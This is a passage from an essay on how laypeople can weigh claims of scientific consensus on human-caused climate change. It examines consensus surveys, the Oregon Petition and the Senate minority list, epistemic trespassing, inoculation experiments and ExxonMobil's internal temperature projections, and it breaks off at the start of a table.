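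Tol also regrouped the results of earlier studies and got estimates of the consensus ranging from 7 to 100 percent. In a 2016 reply, Cook and researchers who had led several of those studies pointed out that the 7 percent came from a group of people selected because they were unconvinced. Tol got other low figures by including scientists from other specialties, or by counting abstracts with no stated position as not endorsing the consensus. By that rule geologists would not agree on plate tectonics, because hardly anyone who writes about it today explicitly affirms it. Cook's side was right on these points, and Tol had never disputed the main conclusion. *24 errors*, an earlier rebuttal by Cook's team, quotes him as having "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

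Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers published from 2012 to 2020. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125 and discarded 282 that were not about climate science. Four of the remaining 2,718 rejected human-caused warming. This gives 99.85 percent agreement if papers that took no position count as agreeing, and 99.53 percent if one leaves them out, as Cook did. To find dissent that the random sample might have missed, they used software to score all 88,125 papers for words common in earlier contrarian papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and read the 1,000 with the highest scores. In the random sample and this search combined, they found 31 contrarian papers.

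Lynas and colleagues argue that silence about the cause of warming should count as evidence of agreement, because researchers who doubted that humans were changing the climate would hardly publish study after study of the effects without raising the question. This is plausible as a claim about what the researchers believe, but an ecologist who studies how a warmer climate affects frogs has usually not investigated the cause of the warming and accepts the answer from other scientists. Only 20 of the 3,000 abstracts quantified the human contribution. Nineteen called humans the primary cause, and one put the human share below half.

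### Asking the scientists

In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of earth scientists, most of them at American institutions. They invited 10,257 people, and 3,146 completed it. One question was whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures". Overall, 82 percent answered yes. Among climate scientists who had written more than half of their recent papers on climate change, 75 of 77 (97.4 percent) answered yes, compared with only 47 percent of economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels.

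Agreement rises with expertise, as we would expect from Anderson's ranking if the consensus is sound. However, the 97 percent comes from just 77 people, and with so small a sample the true figure could easily be as low as 91 percent. The question was also easy to agree with, since a scientist who thought humans had caused a quarter of the warming could call that a significant contribution and answer yes.

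Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey for a 2021 paper, asking whether the earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Among 153 respondents whose climate expertise they had confirmed independently, 98.7 percent said it was. Those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change from 2015 to 2019 all agreed. This is better evidence than the original survey because respondents had to agree with a stronger claim and the researchers did not rely on them to report their own expertise.

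Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, compiled a list of 1,372 researchers without surveying anyone. They used public statements and petitions about climate change and added the scientists who had contributed to the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science. They then divided the researchers into those who were convinced by the evidence that human emissions had caused most of the warming of the previous half century and those who were unconvinced. Of the 200 researchers with the most climate publications, 97 to 98 percent were convinced. Anderson also cites their finding that the unconvinced had published about half as many papers as the convinced and received far fewer citations.

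Critics objected to the sorting because the IPCC contributors had not signed any declaration of belief and the team had assumed that they accepted the report's conclusions. Anderegg and colleagues replied that 117 of the 619 contributors had also signed a statement on the convinced side, and only one had signed a statement on the other side. Leaving out everyone who qualified only through the IPCC gave similar results.

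A harder problem is that the four statements on the convinced side called for policies. In *What do climate scientists think?*, the climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig (2010) supported examining the credentials of people who speak in public as experts. But they thought the letters were better evidence of political preferences than of scientific beliefs. Signers may not believe every sentence, and someone can accept the science and still oppose cutting emissions. Schmidt and Steig disagreed about the database behind the study. Steig thought some of its classifications went too far, because categorizing people beyond what they themselves have declared risks guilt by association.

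Other critics, Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff, objected to the label "climate denier" and to lumping different kinds of doubters together. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, conceded that their unconvinced group might mix skeptics, deniers and contrarians, but said that separating them would have meant guessing at motives. One researcher objected to being placed in the unconvinced group because of a statement he had signed in 1992. The team answered that moving him would only strengthen its result, since he was the only one of the 50 leading researchers in that group. That is true, but his case also shows that a signature records what someone thought when they signed. Still, few people publicly changed sides. Only three of the 1,372 appeared on both lists, and two of them had signed a statement by mistake.

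A frequent complaint was that journals suppress contrarian papers, so publication counts measure editors' prejudices. Anderegg and colleagues noted that they used Google Scholar, which includes journals friendly to dissenters. They also compared qualifications that journal editors don't control. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30 percent had no documented PhD in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5 percent of a sample of scientists who publish in climate journals. If editors were shutting out equally qualified people, the two groups should have had similar degrees. This answers the simplest form of the complaint well, but it doesn't show that editors treat qualified dissenters fairly.

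*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* makes a similar comparison for 386 contrarians, of whom only 224 had any publications in its database of climate research. Those 224 had 3,367 papers between them, while the 224 most-cited climate scientists had 12,665. This comparison is lopsided because, according to the study's *Addendum*, the researchers chose the scientists for having the most citations, and almost anyone would look unproductive beside them. It is more telling that the other 162 contrarians had no publications in the database at all.

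### What the scientists agreed to

| Study | What the researchers counted | Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | 928 abstracts | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 75%, with no rejections |
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | 77 climate specialists | Human activity is a significant contributing factor | 97.4% |
| Anderegg and colleagues, 2010 | The 200 most-published of 1,372 researchers | Human emissions caused most of the warming of the past half century | 97–98% |
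| Cook and colleagues, 2013 | 4,014 abstracts that took a position, out of 11,944 | Humans are causing global warming | 97.1% |
| Lynas and colleagues, 2021 | 2,718 abstracts, including those with no position | No rejection of human-caused warming | 99.85% |
| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | 153 confirmed climate experts | The earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 98.7% |

Cook's 2016 review put agreement on human-caused warming among publishing climate scientists at 90 to 100 percent, depending on the question, the date and the choice of experts. In a survey of the American Meteorological Society, 78 percent of members who specialized in climate attributed the warming of the past 150 years mostly to humans. Another 10 percent attributed it equally to humans and nature, and 5 percent said only that humans had contributed something. The consensus in this group is therefore 78, 88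 or 93 percent, depending on whether the statement is that humans caused most of the warming, at least half of it, or some of it. None of these figures measures agreement about how bad the effects will be or what governments should do.

A layperson can find the 97 percent figure in seconds, and it supports the correct side, but working out what it is a percentage of takes much longer. Opponents can exploit this by quoting other percentages, such as Tol's, or by circulating lists of dissenters. Few people seem to have taken in the figures anyway. Lynas and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew survey in which only 27 percent of American adults believed that almost all scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate.

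### How much agreement proves

Even if a layperson knows that 97 percent of specialists agree, how strongly that agreement supports the specialists' view depends on how independently they reached it, as Goldman's calculation showed.

An example shows how much difference this makes. Imagine 100 experts who are each right 60 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and who make up their minds separately. Each expert who accepts the claim multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each who rejects it divides them by 1.5. If 97 accept it and three reject it, the combined factor is

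1.5^97 / 1.5^3 = 1.5^94 ≈ 36,000,000,000,000,000

Experts who are individually little better than a coin toss become practically infallible as a group. Now suppose that they all trained in the same departments, use the same data and read one another's papers, so that together they are worth only five independent experts, split in the same proportion. That makes 4.85 in favor and 0.15 against, a difference of 4.7, and the factor is

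1.5^4.7 ≈ 6.7

The evidence is still useful. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 87 percent confident that the consensus is right, which leaves about a one-in-eight chance that it is wrong.

Modest dependence is enough to do this. Statisticians often estimate the effective size of a group of n correlated observations as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between any two. If r is about 0.19 for the experts' errors, 100 experts count as only five independent ones, and 10,000 count as only 5.2. Surveying more scientists makes the percentage more precise, but it does almost nothing to correct a mistake they share.

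The exact percentage also matters little. With five effective experts, 90 percent agreement would justify about 84 percent confidence, and 99.5 percent agreement about 88 percent. Tol and Cook were disagreeing about differences that should hardly change a layperson's mind. Each expert's reliability matters far more. If the five are right 80 percent of the time instead of 60, a 97 percent split multiplies the odds by about 676 and justifies more than 99.8 percent confidence. Scientists who have spent years on a question, with access to good data, may well be that reliable, but a survey of their opinions can't establish that they are.

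### The charge of groupthink

A contrarian can therefore accept the 97 percent figure and still deny that it proves much. Levy describes two versions of this charge. Scientists may privately doubt the consensus but endorse it publicly under political pressure, or they may sincerely adopt it because others hold it. If the public is persuaded of either, it can dismiss all the surveys while accepting their numbers.

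The dependence among scientists that Levy thinks novices can't assess is also part of good science. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory relies on it anyway, and would doubt a hypothesis of her own that seemed to conflict with it. She ignores lines of research that others in her field have abandoned, usually without checking whether they were right. How much deference is healthy varies by specialty, and glaciologists may defer to their colleagues in ways that would be wrong for computational linguists. An outsider who expects scientists to think for themselves may mistake ordinary deference for corruption.

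Defenders of the consensus often reply that any scientist who overturned it would be famous. Levy agrees that the reward exists but doubts that it settles the matter. Gathering strong evidence against such a broad theory would take years and the help of many laboratories, and social and financial pressure could prevent that work from starting. He doesn't believe this has happened in climate science, but he argues that a novice who seriously wonders about it has no good way to find out.

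He is right that no layperson could estimate the correlation in the formula above, and specialists would struggle to do it as well. But a layperson doesn't need the number if there is other evidence against a shared mistake, such as the old temperature projections. If climate modelers had merely copied one another's errors, there would have been no reason to expect the planet to warm as they predicted. This test works even if the modelers had the same teachers. Levy would answer that contrarians also accuse scientists of manipulating the temperature record, which a novice can't easily judge either. However, that accusation has to cover several research groups that keep separate records, as well as shrinking glaciers and rising seas, so a novice would have to believe a good deal more to accept it than to accept that modelers were prone to groupthink.

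The philosopher Boaz Miller took up the same problem in 2013, in a paper about when a consensus is based on knowledge. Researchers may agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias, want to present a united front against an opponent, or have stumbled on the same answer by luck. Miller argued that a consensus deserves deference when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He proposed three conditions:

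- Social calibration: the researchers mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, so that they really are agreeing about the same claim.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: different lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
- Social diversity: the people who agree come from varied backgrounds, such as different countries, sectors and political outlooks, so that one group's interests or prejudices are unlikely to explain their agreement.

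Ambiguous questions can make a survey misstate what scientists believe. In a 2008 survey of climate scientists, 36 percent took "climate change" to mean any change in the climate at any time, for any reason. A scientist using that definition might well say that climate change is not mostly human-made while agreeing completely with the IPCC. Questions like this partly explain the low figures in some early surveys.

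Climate science does well on consilience. The case for human-caused warming combines the physics of greenhouse gases, which scientists worked out long before anyone could detect the warming, with measurements of the air, oceans and ice. Its record on diversity is more mixed. In a 2009 Pew survey only 6 percent of American scientists called themselves Republicans, and a conservative might reasonably wonder whether politics had influenced their views. But American politics can't explain why the national science academies of some 80 countries have endorsed the consensus. They include the academies of China and Russia, whose governments have little in common with American liberals and have large fossil fuel industries to protect.

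Miller's conditions improve on a bare percentage because they concern how the agreement came about. Levy's objection still partly applies, though. A layperson can find out which academies have endorsed a conclusion, but usually has to rely on scientists to judge whether two lines of evidence are really different and whether they agree.

### A consensus that was wrong

Many of the best-qualified people were wrong about continental drift for decades. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, matching rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. Most American geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when evidence from the ocean floor changed their minds. Oreskes wrote a history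 of this episode before she counted climate papers.

An American citizen using Anderson's criteria in 1930 would have sided with the geologists against Wegener, and the geologists were wrong. Wegener had a doctorate in astronomy and worked as a meteorologist, so on a question about geology he would have been at level three of Anderson's ranking, or perhaps four. His critics included leaders of the field. He did well on epistemic responsibility, since he kept revising his book and replying to objections, but replying is only weak evidence of being right.

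The geologists had not behaved especially badly either. Physicists correctly calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were much too weak to move continents. Checking his track record would not have helped his case, because he cited measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving by many meters a year, whereas the Atlantic widens by a few centimeters a year. A layperson could have followed every rule, found nothing suspicious about the experts and still reached a false conclusion.

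Miller's conditions give a better result. Many geologists explained how the same land animals had lived on both sides of an ocean by supposing that land bridges had once crossed it and later sunk. But geophysicists had good evidence that continents are made of lighter rock that floats on denser rock, so a land bridge could not simply sink into the ocean floor. The lines of evidence against drift therefore did not fit together. The consensus was also regional. Alexander du Toit in South Africa, where the rocks match those of South America, strongly supported drift, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could move the continents, which was close to the truth. A citizen who knew this would have seen that there was no worldwide consensus and would have suspended judgment under Anderson's own rule.

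This is easy to say in hindsight, but very few laypeople in 1930 could have found du Toit's work, and fewer still could have seen why sunken land bridges were a problem. The evidence for the correct view was available mainly to other geologists, and most of them failed to act on it. One case cannot show how often a consensus is wrong, only that a high percentage of agreement is not proof.

Contrarians sometimes compare themselves to Wegener because he too defied the majority, but the comparison fits the theory of human-caused warming at least as well. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the planet. Most meteorologists did not believe him, and he would have ranked near the bottom of Anderson's scale.

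## The Oregon Petition: many signatures, few climate scientists

Opponents of climate policy have also counted scientists. By 2008, 31,072 Americans with science degrees had signed the Oregon Petition, about ten times as many as answered Doran and Zimmerman's survey of earth scientists. In *Misleading by Petition*, the psychologist Gary Whittenberger quotes the petition's organizer, Arthur Robinson, as saying that any consensus among American scientists is against the theory of human-caused warming. Someone who compared only the totals might well believe him.

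### A card, a letter and a look-alike article

Robinson, a protein chemist, co-founded the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private research group. In early 1998 he began mailing scientists a card to sign and return. Signers urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions that governments had negotiated the previous December. They also agreed there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that human emissions were causing, or would cause in the foreseeable future, "catastrophic heating of the Earth's atmosphere", and that extra carbon dioxide had many benefits for plants and animals.

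The word "catastrophic" made the card easier to sign. A scientist who thought humans had caused all the recent warming, but expected it to do little harm, could agree with that sentence. Whittenberger counts 20 overlapping propositions in the card's four sentences, and signers could not accept some and reject others. The total therefore doesn't show how many signers reject human-caused warming.

Robinson found recipients through the mailing list of *American Men and Women of Science*, a directory of researchers, and arranged for them to pass packages to colleagues. Jagt (1998) posted much of the package to an online discussion group that April under the title *Global Warming Petition Project*. The package included a covering letter from the physicist Frederick Seitz, who warned that the treaty would ration energy and asked to hear from citizens with "the training necessary to evaluate the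 relevant data". He signed as past president of the National Academy of Sciences and president emeritus of Rockefeller University.

The package also contained an eight-page review of climate research by Robinson, his son Zachary, and two researchers who worked in astrophysics, Sallie Baliunas and Willie Soon. Robinson had laid it out like a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the Academy's journal. According to Anderson, it had a fake volume number, page numbers and publication date. Researchers wrote to the Academy to ask whether someone was trying to fool them. Robinson said he had copied the format only because scientists like to read it, and Seitz later admitted that copying it "was stupid".

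The governing council of the National Academy of Sciences responded on April 20, 1998, with the *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998). The council said that the Academy had nothing to do with the petition and that neither the *Proceedings* nor any other peer-reviewed journal had published the review. It added that the petition did not reflect the Academy's expert reports, one of which had called greenhouse warming a threat "sufficient to merit prompt responses".

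Robinson's package appealed to two of Anderson's marks of expertise by featuring a former president of the Academy, whose field was not climate, and by imitating the layout of a real journal. If the layout confused working scientists, laypeople were unlikely to see through it without help. But the council's statement is a page long and requires no scientific knowledge, so anyone who found it could correct both impressions.

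The review's argument also relied on satellite data that turned out to be flawed. The review called temperatures in the lower atmosphere "a definitive means of testing the validity of the global warming hypothesis", and concluded that the hypothesis had failed because satellites seemed to show a cooling of about 0.05 °C per decade since 1979. Later in 1998, other researchers showed that the satellites had been losing altitude, which made the air appear to cool. The same satellite record, which the contrarians Roy Spencer and John Christy maintain, now shows warming of about 0.16 °C per decade.

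Robinson repeated the mailing in 2007 with an updated review. RealClimate (2007) noted that Baliunas had gone, that another of Robinson's sons had replaced Zachary, and that many of the errors remained. This version did appear in a journal, the *Journal of American Physicians and Surgeons*. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* describes a 2008 press briefing where Robinson explained that he had chosen a doctors' journal because it let him distribute the paper freely. He planned to submit a reworked version to a climate journal once the petition drive was over. Anderson lists taking a claim to the press or to politicians before experts have examined it as a sign of evading peer review. Laypeople often have to guess whether someone has done this, but here they could rely on Robinson's own account.

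### Ranking the signers

Anderson says that laypeople can easily rank almost anyone who makes a scientific claim, because biographies are online. That doesn't work for the petition's signers, since Robinson listed their names without employers or other identifying details. He did publish totals, however, and a layperson can apply the expertise ranking to those. This is how the 31,072 signers divide by degree:

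| Highest degree | Signers | Share | Level in the expertise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's or equivalent | 12,850 | 41% | Two |
| Medical or veterinary | 2,240 | 7% | Two |
| Master's | 6,961 | 22% | None given, but below three |
| PhD | 9,021 | 29% | Three or higher |

So 71 percent of the signers rank below level three. Most also trained outside climate science. Engineers and people with degrees in general science made up 32 percent of the list, and 3,069 signers had trained in medicine. Only 3,697, or 12 percent, claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. Robinson told a Science News reporter that the list included 40 climatologists, 341 meteorologists and 114 atmospheric scientists, who together make up 1.6 percent of the signers.

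Robinson didn't say how many of those 495 people had doctorates. If the share was the same as for the whole list, about 144 would reach level five. The ranking starts to give a person's word much more weight when they have published climate research, and nobody knows how many of those 144 had. Robinson's website mentioned credential checks but didn't explain them. Science News reported that nobody had confirmed what the signers studied or asked whether they still worked in those fields.

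The expertise ranking is a better objection to the petition than the fake names critics often bring up, because it holds even if every signature is genuine. In 1998 pranksters briefly added Charles Darwin, a member of the Spice Girls and characters from *Star Wars* to the list, and Robinson admitted that he had no way to filter out fakes. The pranks showed that his checks were poor, but a few false names are weak evidence about thousands of others.

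Scientific American's *Climate of Uncertainty*, an article from October 2001, went further and contacted some of the signers. The list then had 17,100 names, including 1,400 people who claimed a PhD in a climate-related science. Anderson, who learned of the article from Wikipedia, mistakenly compares the 1,400 with the 31,072 signers on the 2008 list. Her conclusion still holds, but people who rely on summaries pick up mistakes like this one.

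The magazine drew 30 of the 1,400 signatories at random and was able to identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would not sign it again, three didn't remember it, one had died and five never answered. Of the 11 who still agreed, one was an active climate researcher, two others had relevant expertise, and eight had signed after an informal evaluation. The magazine estimated from this that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition.

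Scientific American didn't show its arithmetic, but the figure fits the three supporters with relevant expertise among the 20 people who gave an answer:

3/20 × 1,400 = 210

If the signers who joined later resembled the earlier ones, the 2008 list would have contained

210 × 31,072/17,100 ≈ 380

such people, or 1.2 percent of the total. Counting only active climate researchers, one in 20 instead of three, gives about 130. These are rough numbers. With a sample of 20, the true share of supporters with relevant expertise could easily be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent, which would mean between 45 and 530 people on the 2001 list. Even the highest of these figures is a small part of the petition.

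The sample also gives some reason to doubt that the signatures were independent. Nine of the 20 who answered did not stand by their signatures, and most of the other 11 had relied on an informal evaluation. Anderson suspects that the enclosed review influenced them. If it did, their signatures add little evidence to the review itself, just as the disciples Goldman describes add little to the word of the expert they follow. Robinson had sent everyone the same one-sided review, so he could expect many of them to make the same mistakes.

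He also never reported how many cards he mailed or how many people disagreed, so there is no percentage to compare with the surveys. American universities award well over 200,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering every year, and all those graduates could sign, so a view held by only a tiny minority could still attract 31,000 signatures. The total has barely moved since, reaching 31,487 by spring 2023, according to Skeptical Science.

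A post on the free-market energy blog MasterResource argues that the signers' lack of specialization is an advantage. It treats the petition as a form of peer review, in which thousands of scientists from many fields found that a small specialty had strayed from good practice. If climate scientists were guilty of groupthink, outsiders might be the first to notice. But a peer reviewer reads the work in question and explains what is wrong with it. The signers were sent a summary written by opponents of that work, and they only had to return a signature.

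### A Senate list with biographies

James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the U.S. Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, had his staff compile a different kind of list. They published about 400 names in 2007, more than 650 in December 2008 and more than 700 in 2009. In the 2008 version, the committee's *U. S. Senate Minority Report* (2008), they boasted of having 12 times as many scientists as the 52 who wrote the summary of the IPCC's 2007 report. The comparison is poor because more than 600 scientists contributed to the IPCC's volume on physical science alone.

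Inhofe's staff gave each person's position, biography and own words, which made the list much easier to check than Robinson's. The Center for Inquiry, which promotes science and secularism, looked for published research by 687 of the people on it. Its researchers reported in Grist's *Senate Minority Report on Global Warming Not Credible* (2009) that they could definitely identify only about 10 percent as climate scientists. For about 80 percent, they found no published research even remotely related to climate. Meteorologists were the largest professional group, and some of them had no scientific publications and simply reported the weather. Almost 4 percent of the people had made statements that largely accepted the consensus.

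The Center for Inquiry was not neutral, and its researchers called their results preliminary. But they reached much the same conclusion as the blogger whose check Anderson had found through Wikipedia. They also acknowledged that the list included some outstanding scientists.

Some of those scientists disagreed with the consensus less than their inclusion suggests. EDF (2008), an environmental group, gave the example of Duncan Wingham from the earlier list of 400. Wingham had observed that the Antarctic ice sheet was growing and thought this did not support the idea that global warming was already having effects. EDF replied that climate models predicted such growth in the near term because a warmer atmosphere brings more snow to Antarctica.

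Joanne Simpson's case is worse. She was the first woman to earn a PhD in meteorology, and the opening highlights of the 2008 report quote her as saying that "as a scientist I remain skeptical". They leave out that in the same statement, published on a colleague's blog, she wrote that the country had to act on the IPCC's recommendations to reduce emissions in case the models were right. Anderson counts quoting people out of context as a sign of dishonesty, and a layperson could have caught this example by searching for Simpson's words and reading the full statement.

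### Dissenters who rank high

Rankings and percentages help laypeople discount large groups of unqualified dissenters, but a few contrarians are very distinguished scientists. In 2010 Scientific American reported that 2.5 percent of the 200 most-published climate researchers in Anderegg's study were unconvinced, which comes to five people. That is few, but a television producer or senator who wants a dissenting expert needs only one. Lippard (2009), in *Who are the climate change skeptics?*, notes that the skeptics with the best climate credentials tend to have taken part in the IPCC's work. John Christy, for example, was a lead author of its 2001 report. Their participation undermines the complaint that the IPCC shuts dissenters out, but their credentials also mean that laypeople can't dismiss every dissenter as unqualified.

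Seitz was a pioneer of solid-state physics and had received the National Medal of Science. On the expertise ranking, he was at level eight in that field but level three on climate. His title still impressed people. In a mailing-list discussion among coral researchers that included Lawrence's *Global Warming Theory (Douglas Fenner)*, one participant reminded doubters that Seitz had headed the Academy and estimated that at least 90 percent of the names on the petition were valid. Seitz's career is not evidence that strangers filled in their cards honestly. This fits Levy's view that people mostly use credentials to extend trust they already have.

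William Happer, a Princeton physicist, is a similar case. Inhofe's staff said he had written more than 200 papers, had directed energy research at the US Department of Energy and was a member of the National Academy of Sciences. These credentials are accurate, and a reader who treated Academy membership as the highest mark of expertise would rank him at the top. But Anderson's ranking requires leadership in the field in question, and Happer made his name in atomic physics and optics.

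Philosophers call what Seitz and Happer did epistemic trespassing, a term Nathan Ballantyne popularized. As Levy defines it, experts trespass when they settle a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence themselves. They can repeat what the specialists say, or question one of their conclusions, without trespassing. Trespassers are usually less reliable than specialists and may not know enough about the field to notice their own mistakes. Because of their status, they can also mislead more people than an amateur can.

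Seitz's letter asked thousands of scientists to use their general training to evaluate climate data outside their fields. Robinson thought this was reasonable. In an email that Whittenberger quotes, he called climate science "a very simple discipline" whose data anyone could easily understand. Whittenberger wonders how Robinson would react if scientists from other fields said this about his own research on proteins. Robinson's own review relied on a cooling trend that did not exist, which suggests that climate data are harder to understand than he claimed.

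Trespassing isn't always a mistake. Ballantyne allows that an expert's skills sometimes transfer to another field, and Levy adds that outsiders may be more reliable than the specialists if a field is corrupt. Levy suggests that a bad track record for the whole field would be a clear sign of corruption. Climate science has no such record, because most of its early temperature projections were consistent with what happened.

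The philosopher Johnny Brennan used Happer to show how hard trespassers are to recognize. Brennan considers Happer a trespasser because he is a physicist, but asks how a novice could know that. Levy thinks the problem is even harder than Brennan realized. Climate science draws on physics and many other subjects, so being a physicist doesn't prove someone is outside the field. A novice would have to know where climate science ends and which skills carry over into it. Levy argues that this takes expertise too, and that a novice who tries to identify trespassers is doing something very much like trespassing.

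Contrarians have noticed the same difficulty. The post on MasterResource jokes that if physicists don't count, people should ignore James Hansen, who also trained as one. That is a fair reply to anyone who judges scientists by their degree. But at levels six to eight Anderson asks what research people have done, which makes Hansen and Happer easy to tell apart. By 1988 Hansen had been publishing influential climate research for years, whereas Happer's 200 papers were mostly about other subjects.

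Laypeople who look up a person's publications have to check that they are about climate. The public table *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science* ranks signers of skeptical statements by citations to their fourth-most-cited work, so that a single famous paper doesn't decide the order. Lippard found that the most-cited scientist on one such list was Lubos Motl, a theoretical physicist with no publications containing the word "climate". Another person on the list had a doctorate in welding technology.

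Levy is right about borderline cases. Happer knows a great deal about how light interacts with gases, which matters for how carbon dioxide traps heat, so he could arguably claim level four. A novice can't easily tell how much this helps him understand clouds or oceans. But most of the dissenters are clearly not borderline cases. A novice can see that veterinary medicine is not part of climate science without understanding how climate science relates to physics. The few dissenters who are borderline cases, though, are the ones contrarians most like to quote.

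Richard Lindzen is speaking within his own field when he comments on climate science. He was a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report. He helped explain why the winds high above the equator reverse direction about every 14 months. He belongs at level eight in Anderson's ranking, alongside the leading defenders of the consensus, so a citizen who compared him with any of them would find no clear difference in rank.

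Lindzen also did much of what Anderson asks of a responsible scientist. In 2001 he and two colleagues proposed in a scientific journal that warming would reduce the high clouds over the tropics and let more heat escape. Other teams tested the idea and mostly found the effect to be much weaker or missing. Lindzen replied and published further work. A layperson could see that the scientists disagreed but could not tell which side had the stronger case.

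In Lindzen's case, then, a citizen has to rely on how many equally qualified people disagree with him. In 2017 he sent President Trump a petition urging the United States to leave the UN climate convention. Unlike Robinson's list, the *Petition* (2017) gives degrees and positions for signers. They agreed that the warming from carbon dioxide would be "benign". Twenty-two of Lindzen's colleagues in MIT's climate program then wrote to Trump that they did not share this view. Hardwig suggested getting this kind of evidence from other experts.

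It also helps to check what a dissenter denies. Lindzen accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet and that people have increased it, but he argues that the warming will be small because the climate is not very sensitive. He disagrees with his colleagues mainly about how sensitive it is, a question that is still partly open. Citing him as proof that scientists doubt human-caused warming overstates his position.

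### Warning people about the petition

People kept using the petition long after the Academy disowned it. A January 2017 printout of the Global Warming Petition Project's web page about its review article became an exhibit in a case before Missouri's utility regulator. According to the page, a review article must cite peer-reviewed research so that readers can check its claims. This is true, but a review can cite peer-reviewed papers without having passed peer review itself, and a layperson could easily confuse the two.

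Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues measured the petition's influence in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). They first asked a national sample of Americans to rate popular false claims about climate change for familiarity and persuasiveness. Respondents rated the petition's claim that more than 31,000 scientists had found no evidence for dangerous warming as the most compelling.

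In the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 2,167 Americans into six groups. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change, before and after their group's task. One group only did a word puzzle. The other five saw a message that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed, a screenshot of the petition's website, or both. Two of these five also read a warning before they saw the screenshot. One group read a general warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make scientists seem divided. The other read a detailed warning, which added that some of the petition's signatures were fake and that fewer than 1 percent of the signers had a background in climate science.

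| What participants saw | Average change in estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| 97 percent message | +20 percentage points |
| Petition | −9 |
| 97 percent message, then petition | +0.5 |
| 97 percent message and general warning, then petition | +6.5 |
| 97 percent message and detailed warning, then petition | +13 |

A screenshot of the petition therefore cancelled almost all of the effect of the consensus message. The general warning preserved about a third of it, and the detailed warning preserved nearly two thirds. In a 2020 follow-up, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the protection lasted at least a week.

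These results are evidence that laypeople use information about expertise when they have it. When participants learned how few signers were climate scientists, they gave the petition less weight, as the expertise ranking implies they should. But van der Linden's team had applied the ranking for them and told them the result just before they needed it. Outside an experiment, people often see the petition first and have to work out for themselves what is wrong with it.

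John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker came closer to testing that ability in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). Participants read about the petition, some of them after a warning that explained how campaigns use fake experts. The warning's example was an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians, and it didn't mention the petition. Without the warning, reading about the petition made supporters of unregulated markets less likely to accept human-caused warming. With the warning, this effect disappeared, which suggests that people can recognize the trick in a new case after seeing it explained in another.

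## Industry-funded dissent: what conflicts of interest reveal

Critics of the Oregon Petition mostly asked who had signed it, but they also asked who paid Willie Soon, who helped write the review that Robinson mailed out with it. Anderson puts conflicts of interest first on her list of signs of dishonesty. This criterion seems the easiest for laypeople to apply, because they can see why an oil company might prefer one answer to another without understanding the atmosphere.

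Goldman's way of weighing testimony gives a rough idea of how much funding should matter. As before, if an expert accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, her acceptance of a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by four. Now suppose an oil company pays a climate scientist, who then affirms human-caused warming only 40 percent of the time if it is real and 2 percent of the time if it is not. Her denial would multiply the odds against human-caused warming by only 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, while her affirmation would multiply the odds in its favor by 0.40/0.02, or 20.

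Laypeople should therefore discount testimony that suits the sponsor, but give extra weight to testimony that doesn't. Someone who ignores everyone funded by the oil industry misses the second kind. A sponsor's interest in a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false. If a person would deny warming whatever the evidence, their denial isn't evidence for or against it.

### ExxonMobil's forecasts and its advertisements

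Exxon's scientists were studying global warming by the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists for temperature forecasts. They found 16 projections in 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic coauthors, and had taken the other four from outside research.

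The team then compared each projection with the temperatures observed through 2019, using the tests that Hausfather and colleagues had applied to academic forecasts. Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) were consistent with observations, two projected too much warming and four too little. After the team allowed for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide, 12 of the 16 were consistent. Because some projections were high and low versions from a single graph, the team also counted each graph or table once, which gave 10 out of 12 (83 percent). Supran and colleagues therefore report a range of 63 to 83 percent.

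On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and academic and government scientists expected 0.19 °C. Their average skill scores were 67 and 69 percent, respectively. Two of the projections appear in both sets, but leaving them out makes almost no difference.

Executives told the public something else. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and Supran and colleagues set later statements beside what the scientists had reported:

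| Question | What company scientists reported | What the company or its chief executive said in public |
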